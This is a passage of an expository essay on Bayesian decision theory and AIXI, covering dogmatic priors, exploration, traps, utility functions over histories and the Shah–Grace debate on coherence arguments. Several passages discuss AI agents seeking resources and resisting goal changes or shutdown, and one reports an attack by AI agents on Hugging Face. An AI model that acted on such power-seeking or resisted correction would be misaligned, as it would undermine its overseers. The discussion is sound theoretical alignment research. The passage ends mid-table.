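By Bayes' theorem, an observation changes the relative weights of two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities. The punishing environment and the original mixture differ only in what follows a departure. While the agent obeys, everything it sees is equally likely under both, so their weights are still 10/11 and 1/11 after a million steps. A single departure would be informative, since any reward above 0 afterwards would rule out the punishing environment. But the agent thinks there is a 10/11 chance that it would lose all its future rewards by departing, and given that belief it is right not to try.

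AIXI does learn about the path it takes. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. In the prediction example, the agent correctly comes to expect a third of the possible reward. Its beliefs about actions it never takes need not improve.

The choice of prior matters much less in pure prediction, because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. When an ideal predictor with a universal prior predicts a computable sequence of bits, the complexity of the sequence limits the number of errors, and a different Turing machine changes this limit only by a constant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for learned predictors, but notes that the constants may be large. If the complexities on two machines differ by up to c bits, their prior weights can differ by a factor of 4ᶜ, which for ten bits is about a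 million. Still, the factor doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no such theorem for AIXI.

Avoiding dogmatic priors doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a milder version affects every universal prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) presents Laurent Orseau's proof that, whichever universal prior it uses, AIXI stops exploring too early in some computable environment. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and the other leads to a detour with no reward, which lasts so long that discounting makes anything after it almost worthless. If AIXI took the detour infinitely often, its expected reward at those moments would have to fall towards zero, since it learns to predict the results of its own policy. But AIXI gives the true environment a positive weight in its beliefs, and in that environment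 it could always get 1/2 by staying. So its expected reward can't fall that far, and it takes the detour only finitely many times. If the detour begins to lead to a reward of 1 at every step after AIXI has stopped taking it, AIXI never finds out. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

### Agents with a finite lifetime

If the agent cares only about its first m steps, the policy no longer has to be computable or have a value above a fixed ε. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy for all m steps and has no other optimal action at any of them.

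This follows from the dogmatic prior. There are finitely many actions, observations and rewards, so there are finitely many histories of up to m steps. The universal mixture gives the policy a value above zero after each of these histories, because some environment with positive weight rewards it. The smallest of these values is therefore above zero too. If it is 0.003, setting ε to 0.002 makes the agent follow the policy for all m steps. The policy can be uncomputable in general, since a finite table can list everything it does in those m steps.

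Another construction makes all policies optimal under a single prior. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Before the agent's life begins, the environment tosses a fair coin for each of the m steps. If the coin for a step lands heads, the environment swaps the two actions at that step. Whatever the agent does, the actions that take effect are then a random string of zeros and ones. Learning how one coin landed doesn't help with the next, because each coin applies to only one step. So every policy has the same expected reward. The uniform prior over the four umbrella pairs had the same effect, but this *indifference prior* gives a positive weight to every computable environment.

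The indifference prior depends on a strange choice of Turing machine. Every program on this machine must begin with the m coin tosses, so an agent that lives for 1,000 steps has no environment with a program shorter than 1,000 bits. If the agent lives longer but the machine stays the same, its policies may no longer have the same expected utility. The dogmatic prior doesn't depend on a fixed lifetime.

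### Every policy is admissible

Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means admissible with environments in place of worlds. Leike and Hutter later showed that this does not distinguish AIXI from other policies, since every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

The proof uses "buddy environments". Suppose a rival dominates some policy. The two policies must differ somewhere, so both can reach some history after which they take different actions. We can build an environment that first produces this history. It then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes the original policy's next action, and 0 for ever otherwise. The original policy does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't dominate it. The buddy environment is computable even if the policy is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and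 one action.

This goes further than the result for pairs of worlds and observations, which still ruled out burning money for no reason. Here, the possible environments include one where people get paid to burn money, so no action is wasteful in every environment.

Leike's thesis extends the proof to policies that randomise. If an agent takes some action with probability 0.5 and its rival takes it with probability 0.3, the agent does better in an environment that gives a reward of 1 for ever after this action and 0 for ever otherwise. The raincoat previously dominated tossing a private coin to decide about the umbrella, but the coin toss now becomes admissible too.

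Admissibility therefore excludes no policy in this setting. This doesn't make every policy exactly optimal under a universal prior when the agent lives for ever, because the dogmatic construction requires a computable policy whose value stays above ε. With infinitely many environments, a policy can be admissible without being Bayes-optimal. But the policies that the construction doesn't cover are either uncomputable or have almost no expected reward.

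### Is there a right universal prior?

A natural response is to look for a universal prior that isn't arbitrary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defends AIXI's standard prior as "not an arbitrary choice" and derives it from the theory of computation. It also describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior.

The second claim is true, but it holds for any agent that maximises expected reward under its own prior, including a dogmatic one. The choice of prior also matters for measuring intelligence. The Legg–Hutter score is a policy's average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same prior as the score, but Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a different universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The derivation supports giving more weight to environments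 with shorter programs, but it doesn't determine which machine should run the programs.

Markus Müller tried to settle this by asking how easily universal machines simulate one another. He looked for a stable distribution over machines that gave the most weight to those that are easy to simulate, but no such distribution exists. Averaging over the machines doesn't avoid the choice either, because someone still has to choose the weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, considers a predictor that starts with a prior over all universal machines. He proves that the resulting average is the prior of another universal machine. Every such prior can also be written as an average of this kind. The need to choose weights isn't a criticism of Young's proposal, since he studies prediction and wants to model learning from a dataset.

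People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point", a choice people converge on because they expect others to make it too. If this machine also has short programs for the tools used in the proofs, the constants in the guarantees are small, and the exact choice of machine matters little for prediction.

For an agent that acts, requiring two machines to run each other's programs with few extra bits does not rule out dogmatic priors. Leike and Hutter calculate that for ε = 0.1, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs at most four extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of the programs that describe the ordinary machine and the policy, so it is small for a simple policy such as doing nothing. Whether a general preference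 for simplicity could still rule out such priors is a separate question.

### Making the agent explore

One can also keep the prior and change how the agent uses it. Leike and Hutter suggest adding exploration. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, normally acts like AIXI but explores for a while whenever it expects to learn enough. Over time, its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal prior it starts with, provided its planning horizon doesn't grow too fast. Another approach is optimism, where the agent acts on a favourable hypothesis that its experience hasn't yet ruled out, so it tends to try actions it hasn't tried before.

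*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a third method, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that environment until nearly all the discount weight that remained at the time of the draw has passed, and then it draws again. With the dogmatic prior for ε = 0.1, each draw has a 1 in 11 chance of coming from the original mixture, so the agent soon tries something other than the policy that the prior favours. If no punishment follows, it never draws the punishing environment again.

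Leike and colleagues prove that under Thompson sampling, the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero over time, as long as its prior gives positive weight to the true environment. The agent may still make bad mistakes infinitely often, but they become less likely over time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends Thompson sampling as a way around the dogmatic prior.

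The guarantee comes without a rate, so it may be of little use within a realistic number of steps. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated agent could collect a reward of 0.05 nearby or travel upstream towards a much larger one. The agent chose using randomly drawn estimates of the rewards, a method related to Thompson sampling. When its prior for untried moves had an average of 0, some draws were optimistic enough to send it upstream, and it found the large reward. With an average of −1, it stayed with the small reward permanently in 80% of the runs, even though this prior was only pessimistic and not designed to protect a particular policy.

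Exploration also lowers expected reward by the agent's own standards. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine where one arm is known to pay 0.99, and one of 100 other arms pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 100 pulls, an agent that maximises expected reward takes the safe arm and loses about 1 in total compared with an agent that knew the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. An agent that explores in this way isn't maximising expected reward under the prior it uses for its draws. But exploration doesn't make it any more informative to say that an agent maximises expected utility, because if the agent has a finite lifetime and doesn't randomise, its exploring policy is the only optimal one under some other universal prior.

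Traps, which are situations the agent can never leave, are a more serious problem. Suppose that in one environment taking the first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever and taking the second leads to 0 for ever, and that in another environment the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot find out beforehand which environment it is in, and whichever action it takes, it gets 0 for ever in one of them. An agent that must learn to act optimally in every environment has to try apparent traps too, since one of them might hide a large reward. Leike's thesis credits Toby Ord with this formulation: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." Once the agent is in a real trap, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as acting optimally.

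*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that normally maximises expected reward under its prior, but hands control to a trusted mentor's policy when the reward it expects falls too low. This limits the harm that exploration can do, but it requires a mentor whose policies are already safe.

Some Bayesian agents need neither a mentor nor added exploration. Hutter proved that maximising expected reward leads to optimal behaviour in the long run if two conditions hold. The first is that the prior covers only environments with finitely many states where the agent can always get back to any state. The second is that the agent's planning horizon keeps growing, which leaves it enough time to recover from a bad experiment. Such a prior gives no probability to hell, because none of these environments contains a state that the agent can't leave. But whoever builds the agent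 must know in advance that no mistake is permanent, and this is false for any agent that can be destroyed.

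## Can the utilities be adjusted to the same effect?

The agents in the earlier examples behave oddly because they have odd beliefs, such as that forecasts are usually wrong or that departing from a policy leads to hell. An agent with accurate beliefs can behave in exactly the same way if its utilities are odd.

### Raising the stakes

Suppose the agent correctly believes that rain and dry weather are equally likely and that the forecast is right 80% of the time, but it minds a wrong choice 16 times as much when the forecast was also wrong. A policy's expected loss is the sum, over the four pairs of weather and forecast, of each pair's probability times the policy's loss in that case, so only these products affect the choice.

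| | Rain, "rain" | Rain, "dry" | Dry, "rain" | Dry, "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Loss from a wrong choice | 1 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Product | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Product divided by the total | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The bottom row is the prior that made it best to reverse the forecast when every wrong choice had a loss of 1, so the agent ranks the policies as it did then. Reversing the forecast has an expected loss of 0.8, always taking or always leaving the umbrella has 2, and following the forecast has 3.2. After a forecast of "rain", the agent still thinks that rain has a probability of 0.8. But leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.8 and taking it has 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, so the agent leaves it. Any factor above 4 would have been enough.

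The same trade works between any two priors p and q with full support. If we multiply the losses in each pair by q/p, an agent with prior p ranks all policies as an agent with prior q and the original losses does. By the earlier result about pairs, any policy that picks only admissible actions is therefore optimal for an agent with accurate beliefs under some rescaling of its losses.

The stakes must vary with the forecast as well as the weather. If a wrong choice is c times worse in Rain, whatever the forecast, the effect is the same as raising the prior probability of rain, and no value of c makes it best to reverse the forecast. Rescaling can't change which of two actions is better for a given pair of weather and forecast, so taking the umbrella and burning ten pounds is still worse than just taking the umbrella.

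### Measuring beliefs with bets

Economists call a utility function *state-dependent* if the value of an outcome varies with the state of the world. For example, ten pounds may be worth more to somebody on a wet day, when it would pay for a taxi home. State-dependence isn't irrational, but it makes beliefs hard to measure.

Savage defined an agent's probabilities through its choices. Mongin (2018) notes that Savage's concept of subjective probability, like that of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, rests on a basic model of betting. Suppose we offer the agent either £10 if it rains or £10 if it stays dry, and it picks the bet on rain. If £10 is worth the same to the agent in both cases, it must think that rain is at least as likely as not. But if £10 is worth four times as much to it in the rain, it will prefer this bet whenever its probability of rain, p, is above 0.2, because 4p is then greater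 than 1 − p. An agent that is indifferent between the bets might therefore have a probability of 0.5 and value £10 equally in both cases, or have a probability of 0.2 and value £10 four times as much in the rain.

Savage's axioms require an agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state. An agent that prefers £10 to £5 when it rains must also prefer it when it is dry. The agent that needs a taxi meets this requirement, because multiplying all its utilities in Rain by 4 leaves their order unchanged. Savage's theorem yields a single probability function only if we also assume that the size of the utilities doesn't vary between states, and choices among bets can't confirm that assumption. Knowing how much the agent values £10 in the rain compared with £10 in dry weather would help, but the agent never has to choose between the two, because it never chooses the weather.

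### Utilities over whole histories

So far, the utilities have still favoured the right choice for the weather in every pair. If they may favour anything, no policy is left out. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple construction. Let h be the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let a be its next action. Then set

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy picks a after h, and 0 otherwise.

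The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step if it follows the policy, and no other policy can do better. This works under every prior, so the agent's beliefs no longer matter. It works even for the agent that burns ten pounds each morning, since that agent gets a point for doing so. The dogmatic prior, by contrast, kept AIXI on its policy by making it expect a bad future if it deviated.

A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out a gap in this version. Suppose a policy tells the agent to switch itself off at step three. An agent that follows the policy collects 3 points. If it refuses at step three, it loses that point, but it might then return to the policy for ten more steps and end up with 12. The agent must therefore get 0 at every step from its first departure onward, which makes refusing worth only 2. Shah agreed, and said he had been thinking of an agent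 that acts for ever.

Shah was answering an argument about advanced AI that starts from *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy. If humans could notice such a failure in a superintelligent system, the system could notice it too and would presumably have fixed it. So we should expect the system to look like an expected-utility maximiser. Many people think such agents are dangerous, because almost any goal gives an agent reasons to acquire resources and to stop others from changing its goal.

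Shah accepts that such a system would look like an expected-utility maximiser, but denies that this tells us anything about its goals. He gives three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. All three maximise the utility function above, but none seems to be pursuing a goal. Since every behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't infer that a system has a goal from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

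The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't fill the gap. It concerns gambles, and Shah considers a deterministic universe that an AI can predict perfectly. The AI faces no gambles there, so the theorem requires only that its preferences be transitive, meaning that if it chooses X over Y and Y over Z, it also chooses X over Z. If AI is dangerous, it should be dangerous in that universe too, and it is hard to see how the danger could follow from transitivity alone.

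The usual worry about slightly wrong utility functions also changes when the functions range over histories, because a small error need not be catastrophic. If someone mistakenly assigns the value 1 to one history in which a person needlessly stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong, but no catastrophe follows. The familiar disasters come from errors about broad concepts, such as what people care about. Shah expects a system that stores and maximises an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that fits inside a system has to be fairly simple. But that expectation rests on how the system works and doesn't follow from the theorem.

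### Counting outcomes more finely

Philosophers had met the same problem while defending the axioms of expected-utility theory against counterexamples. Suppose a walker picks an umbrella over a raincoat, a raincoat over going without either, and going without either over an umbrella. These choices form a cycle, so they seem to break the rule that preferences must be transitive.

The walker can reply that we have miscounted the outcomes. Taking an umbrella instead of a raincoat is sensible, but taking an umbrella instead of braving the weather is fussy, so these are different outcomes. Splitting the other two options in the same way gives six outcomes instead of three. Each of the walker's three choices is then between a separate pair of outcomes, so the choices are not circular. Counting outcomes as different whenever any detail differs is called *fine individuation*.

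Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, asks what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to be a theory of practical rationality, and he objects that fine individuation "threatens to trivialize the axioms". To show that the walker's preferences are cyclic, we would now need to know which of the two umbrella outcomes the walker prefers. No choice could show this, because someone offered two outcomes has those two as alternatives, so one of them can't also be "the umbrella when the only alternative was a raincoat". The question about £10 in the rain and £10 in dry weather had the same problem. Dreier adds that even without fine individuation, choices never prove that someone's preferences are intransitive, because the options come at different times and may differ in other ways that matter.

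Dreier proposes asking people whether they were making such distinctions. If the walker says that an umbrella is just an umbrella, the three choices are inconsistent after all. This restores some content, but the case against the walker now depends on what the walker says as well as on the choices.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine the strategy of redescribing outcomes in three well-known cases. In one, from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest declines the only apple in a bowl but takes an apple when there are two. Adding a second apple reverses the guest's preference if the only outcomes are "apple" and "nothing". If we distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of several, the preference doesn't reverse, and politeness explains both choices.

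The Allais paradox is another example. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning £1 million has utility 1, the first choice requires the utility of £5 million to be below 1.1, and the second requires it to be above 1.1.

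The redescription adds regret. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing when there was no certain million to turn down, so suppose it has a utility of −5, and let £5 million have a utility of 1.5. The first gamble then has an expected utility of 0.15 + 0.89 − 0.05 = 0.99, slightly less than the certain million's utility of 1. In the other choice, which involves no such regret, the preferred gamble has an expected utility of 0.15 and the alternative has 0.11, so both preferences now fit expected-utility maximisation.

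The third case is the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If every bet has the same prize, the first preference suggests they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. The conflict disappears if losing a bet with unknown odds counts as worse than losing one with known odds.

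Each of these redescriptions is plausible, but the same method could be used to justify any choice. John Broome answers in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. If the walker has no reason to care which garment stayed at home, all the umbrella outcomes count as one, and the walker's preferences are circular again. The polite guest's outcomes still count as different, because good manners are a reason to prefer one to the other.

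This restores content to the axioms, but that content comes from the judgements about reasons. For example, whether the Allais choices are rational now depends on whether it is rational to mind the regret, which the axioms don't settle. Broome's principle also leaves a lot of freedom. Somebody who planned a picnic around a forecast has a reason to mind the rain more when the forecast was "dry". The principle allows the two outcomes to differ but doesn't limit by how much, and in the umbrella example any factor above 4 makes it best to reverse the forecast. It doesn't restrict beliefs either, so an agent that thinks most forecasts are wrong can reverse them without drawing unusual distinctions between outcomes.

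Broome uses the problem against *moderate Humeanism*, the view that any preferences are rationally acceptable as long as they are consistent. If people may draw whatever distinctions they like, almost any preferences count as consistent. If they may not, rationality restricts what they can care about, which is what a Humean wanted to deny. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the moderate view by arguing that standard decision theory presupposes a description of the problem that already captures everything relevant to the agent, so the theory can't settle whether that description is legitimate. This may save the Humean, but it also means that nobody can use the theory to criticise a choice until the description is settled.

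A less philosophical remedy is to keep the redescription fixed and test it against the agent's other choices. Suppose we raise the chance of £5 million in the Allais gamble to 20% and lower the chance of £1 million to 79%. With the utilities above, the gamble is worth 0.30 + 0.79 − 0.05 = 1.04, so the agent has to take it. Somebody who still refuses doesn't have those utilities. A defender could assign the regret a utility below −5, but each such change must also fit all the agent's earlier choices.

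The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favours this approach. He would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utility function. He cites work by Pettigrew that restates Buchak's rival to expected-utility theory in this way. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, discuss a book by Richard Bradley that largely endorses redescription. According to Schwarz, they call it "utterly unpractical" to develop models of regret this way. Schwarz accepts that they may be right, and that for some purposes it may be easier to define utility over material goods only and change the rule instead.

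### Utilities over present states

Fine individuation and Shah's construction both let utility depend on how an outcome came about. One remedy is to let utility depend only on the present state of the world, which rules out some behaviour. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or walk round a circle of three rooms, and its utility at each moment depends only on the room it is in. Walking in circles for ever can't be the only optimal policy, because going to the best room and staying there is at least as good. If utility may also depend on the action, giving the agent a point for every clockwise step is enough to make it circle.

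Economists have long used utility functions that seem much less contrived than one that awards a point for every clockwise step, and these can be just as permissive. In a standard growth model, an economy starts each period with capital x and chooses the capital y to leave for the next. Its utility in each period depends only on x and y, and the economy discounts next period's value by a factor δ. Michele Boldrin and Luigi Montrucchio proved in *On the Indeterminacy of Capital Accumulation Paths* (1986) that practically any smooth rule θ for choosing y from x is optimal in some such model, including rules that make the economy fluctuate chaotically.

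The idea behind the proof is short. Take a function F(x, y) that, for each x, is highest when y = θ(x), and let v(x) be its highest value there. Then let the utility in each period be

u(x, y) = F(x, y) − δ v(y).

If v(y) is the value of starting the next period with y, the agent adds δ v(y) for the future. This cancels the last term and leaves F(x, y), so the agent picks θ(x) and gets v(x), as assumed. The utility function can also satisfy the usual economic assumptions that more capital today is better, saving more leaves less to consume, and returns diminish. But the agent may have to discount the future very heavily. For a patient agent, the same assumptions exclude many rules.

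David Abel and colleagues studied the limits of such functions in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A *Markov* reward depends only on the present situation and what the agent does in it. If the agent can see the situation, such a reward can make any single policy optimal by giving a point for the action that policy picks. But it can't express every task. Suppose a parent wants a child either always to take an umbrella or never to take one, and doesn't mind which. If both habits are optimal, taking and leaving the umbrella must be equally good whether the forecast is "rain" or "dry". But then following the forecast and doing the opposite are optimal too. Rewarding the child for repeating yesterday's choice would work, but only if the situation includes yesterday's choice.

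Restricting utility to states also changes which behaviour is typical. In reply to Shah's example of a twitching robot, the researcher Alex Turner pointed to theorems about reward functions that give each state a random reward. For most of these functions, a sufficiently patient agent goes to the part of the world from which it can reach more final states. Suppose a junction leads to one room on the left and three on the right, and the agent stays forever in the room it picks. If we draw each room's value independently from the same distribution, the best room is on the right three times in four. Turner agrees that twitching or doing nothing is optimal for some reward functions, but says it is not optimal for most.

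The result depends on what the random utility functions are defined over. Suppose the room on the left has three buttons that do nothing, and the agent presses one of them when it arrives. If the functions are defined over whole histories, there are now three possibilities on each side, and only half of the functions favour going right. Shah similarly argues that an agent maximising a utility function drawn uniformly over histories of actions and observations is unlikely to look goal-directed. He also asks why we should assume that an AI has preferences over states. He thinks there are good reasons to expect something close to this, but they come from what people are likely to build.

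### Does coherence still push towards goals?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Shah's essay and agreed with its central argument, but doubted that anyone careful had claimed the opposite. Kosoy read Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings Shah was answering, as arguing that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must maximise expected utility, which makes this the right mathematical model for such agents. Kosoy added that this conclusion is empty without further constraints, and that researchers should look for better assumptions. Shah replied that he was deliberately addressing the cruder claim because readers of Yudkowsky's writings did come away with it.

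Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah's argument is about logical implication, when the practical question is about probability. Coherence can make a behaviour less likely without ruling it out. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on whether its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits the behaviour.

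One of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant likes agreeing to things, or wanted exactly this sequence. But if it really wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

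Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, and the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to move once the argument is over. Similarly, a twitching creature with conflicting desires may change its behaviour if it can notice and resolve the conflict.

Grace thinks a creature that sometimes trades one red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to develop a taste for one exact sequence of trades, or an unrelated desire such as riding a dolphin. She expects it to stay much as it was but waste less, and so get more of what it already wanted. She presents this as a guess and doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years.

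Grace's argument needs preferences that exist separately from behaviour. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of her essay that nobody has said what these are. Grace tries to define a preference in a footnote, but she does so in terms of what tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others, which brings her back to behaviour. Ngo compares expected utility to a character's health points in a computer game. One can prove theorems about health points, and they are related to health, but they don't explain what makes a liver healthy. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem about health points would still be very useful if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo accepted this, but thought that anyone who used health points to design an artificial liver would do badly.

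Ngo's objection doesn't remove the difference between the two parked cars. We can often tell that a person is torn between two desires without having a general theory of desire. But the objection limits Grace's argument to agents whose inner workings we understand well enough to identify a conflict. In the case of the twitching robot, she only supposes that there is one.

Grace and Shah ended up largely agreeing. She distinguished having goals weakly (being drawn towards some outcomes at least some of the time) from having them strongly (pursuing them consistently). Shah accepted that coherence arguments can explain how an agent moves from weak goals to strong ones. He had meant to deny only that intelligence alone gives an agent weak goals, and he wasn't sure, for example, that the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Neither of them knew how much pressure there is on an agent with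 very weak goals. Grace summarised the debate in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, and Shah approved the summary. Another commenter noted that "imply" often suggests only that something is likely, and proposed "entail" for the title of Shah's essay, which now uses it.

### Training on outcomes

The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on Shah's essay, where one commenter complained that the essay missed how coherence arguments work in practice. One can always say that an agent that pays for circular trades in a money pump wanted exactly that history of trades. But the commenter argued that if developers train an AI by grading the results of its actions, training will penalise strategies that go round in circles, and preferences for such histories won't survive. The commenter cited the recent attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform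 for sharing AI models, and argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small step would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

Another commenter answered that the case for danger has two parts: a reason to think that an AI cares about outcomes, and an argument that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and power. Training on outcomes is a good reason for the first part, and the commenter thinks there are several others. But it is a fact about how people build AI systems and is not part of any coherence theorem. Because it supports a strong expectation rather than a proof, the commenter thinks there is still room to build a capable AI that cares about something other than outcomes.

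Training also can't remove preferences over histories altogether. It grades what the agent does in the situations that come up, so it penalises a preference for circular trades if the trades lose points. But if a preference over histories leads to the same actions as a preference over outcomes in every training situation, it gets the same grades. The trained agent also still maximises Shah's utility function, which gives it a point for each thing it does. Training changes how well a simpler description in terms of outcomes predicts the agent's behaviour, but it can't settle whether that description will still hold in situations unlike those in training.

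## What do the theorems claim when one prior must serve many decisions?

The constructions so far took one policy and found a prior or a utility function to fit it. The best-known theorems about expected utility start from preferences over a huge range of options, and a single utility function has to fit all those preferences. This demands much more of the agent, because a utility function that fits one choice may not fit the next.

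### Preferences over lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, from the 1940s, concerns *lotteries*, which give each of several outcomes a known probability. It assumes that the agent's preferences over all possible lotteries satisfy four axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley lists them in *There are no coherence theorems*:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one of them as much as the other.
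- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are utilities for the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique once we choose a zero point and a unit.

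Suppose the outcomes are staying dry, getting damp and getting soaked, with utilities of 1 for dry and 0 for soaked. If the agent is indifferent between getting damp for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of dry and a 30% chance of soaked, then damp has a utility of 0.7. This utility determines every other choice between lotteries over the three outcomes. For example, the agent must prefer getting damp to an even chance of dry or soaked, and if it doesn't, no utility function fits its preferences. If we had seen only the choice of damp over the even gamble, we would know only that damp has a utility of at least 0.5.

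The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it places no limits on the agent's beliefs. An agent that expects most forecasts to be wrong can satisfy all four axioms.

### Preferences over acts

Savage's 1954 theorem derives the probabilities as well. In his theory, a possible world is called a *state*, and an *act* assigns an outcome to every state. The agent must rank all such acts, including many it will never face.

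The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, that shared outcome must not affect which act the agent prefers. Suppose two plans would both leave the agent soaked if the forecast is wrong. If we change both plans so the agent stays dry in that case, its preference between them should stay the same.

The other axioms are more technical. The agent must rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and the event it would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. It must prefer at least one outcome to another. Finally, we must be able to divide the states ever more finely, which requires infinitely many of them. In the umbrella problem, we could meet this last condition by adding an endless series of coin tosses.

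From these axioms, Savage derived a prior and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The prior is unique if we also assume, as before, that the size of the utilities doesn't vary between states.

Bets show how one ranking can determine a prior. Suppose we offer the agent tickets that are worth 1 if the forecast is right and nothing otherwise. If it buys them at every price below 0.2 and refuses them at every higher price, it must think the forecast has a 20% chance of being right. When we saw the agent reverse the forecast, we could infer only that this probability was at most 0.5.

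### An umbrella and a ticket

Even one ticket can restore some of the content the complete class theorem lost when we paired worlds with observations. Suppose the agent acts contrary to the forecast and also pays 0.6 for a ticket on the same forecast. We measure money and umbrella mistakes on the same scale, so we can add the losses.

| | Loss if the forecast is right | Loss if the forecast is wrong |
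|---|---|---|
| Reverse the forecast | 1 | 0 |
| Buy the ticket for 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Do both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Toss a coin over the umbrella and decline the ticket | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that reverses the forecast and also buys the ticket loses 0.6 in all four pairs of weather and forecast. Tossing a coin to decide about the umbrella and declining the ticket would lose only 0.5 on average in each pair, so the agent's policy is strictly dominated. No prior can justify the policy, because reversing the forecast is optimal only if the forecast has at most a 50% chance of being right, and buying the ticket is optimal only if that chance is at least 60%.

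Each choice makes sense under some prior, but no single prior justifies both. This agrees with the exact result for pairs, which excludes any policy that picks a dominated action. After a forecast of "rain", "leave the umbrella and buy the ticket" counts as a single action, and it is dominated even though each half would be admissible alone.

The utilities must stay fixed too. In the previous section, an agent with accurate beliefs reversed the forecast because it minded an umbrella mistake 16 times as much when the forecast was also wrong. That agent gives the forecast an 80% chance of being right, so it values the ticket at 0.8 and will pay 0.6 for it. The contradiction appears only if an umbrella mistake costs the same amount of money in every world.

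### Betting on another day

Now suppose the agent reverses the forecast on Monday and on Tuesday buys the ticket, which depends only on Tuesday's forecast. If a possible world records the weather and the forecast on both days, a single prior can make Monday's forecast unreliable and Tuesday's reliable. The table uses a prior under which Monday's forecast has a 20% chance of being right and Tuesday's, independently, has an 80% chance.

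| Monday's forecast | Tuesday's forecast | Probability | Loss from reversing on Monday and buying on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0.64 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| Right | Right | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.04 | 1.6 |

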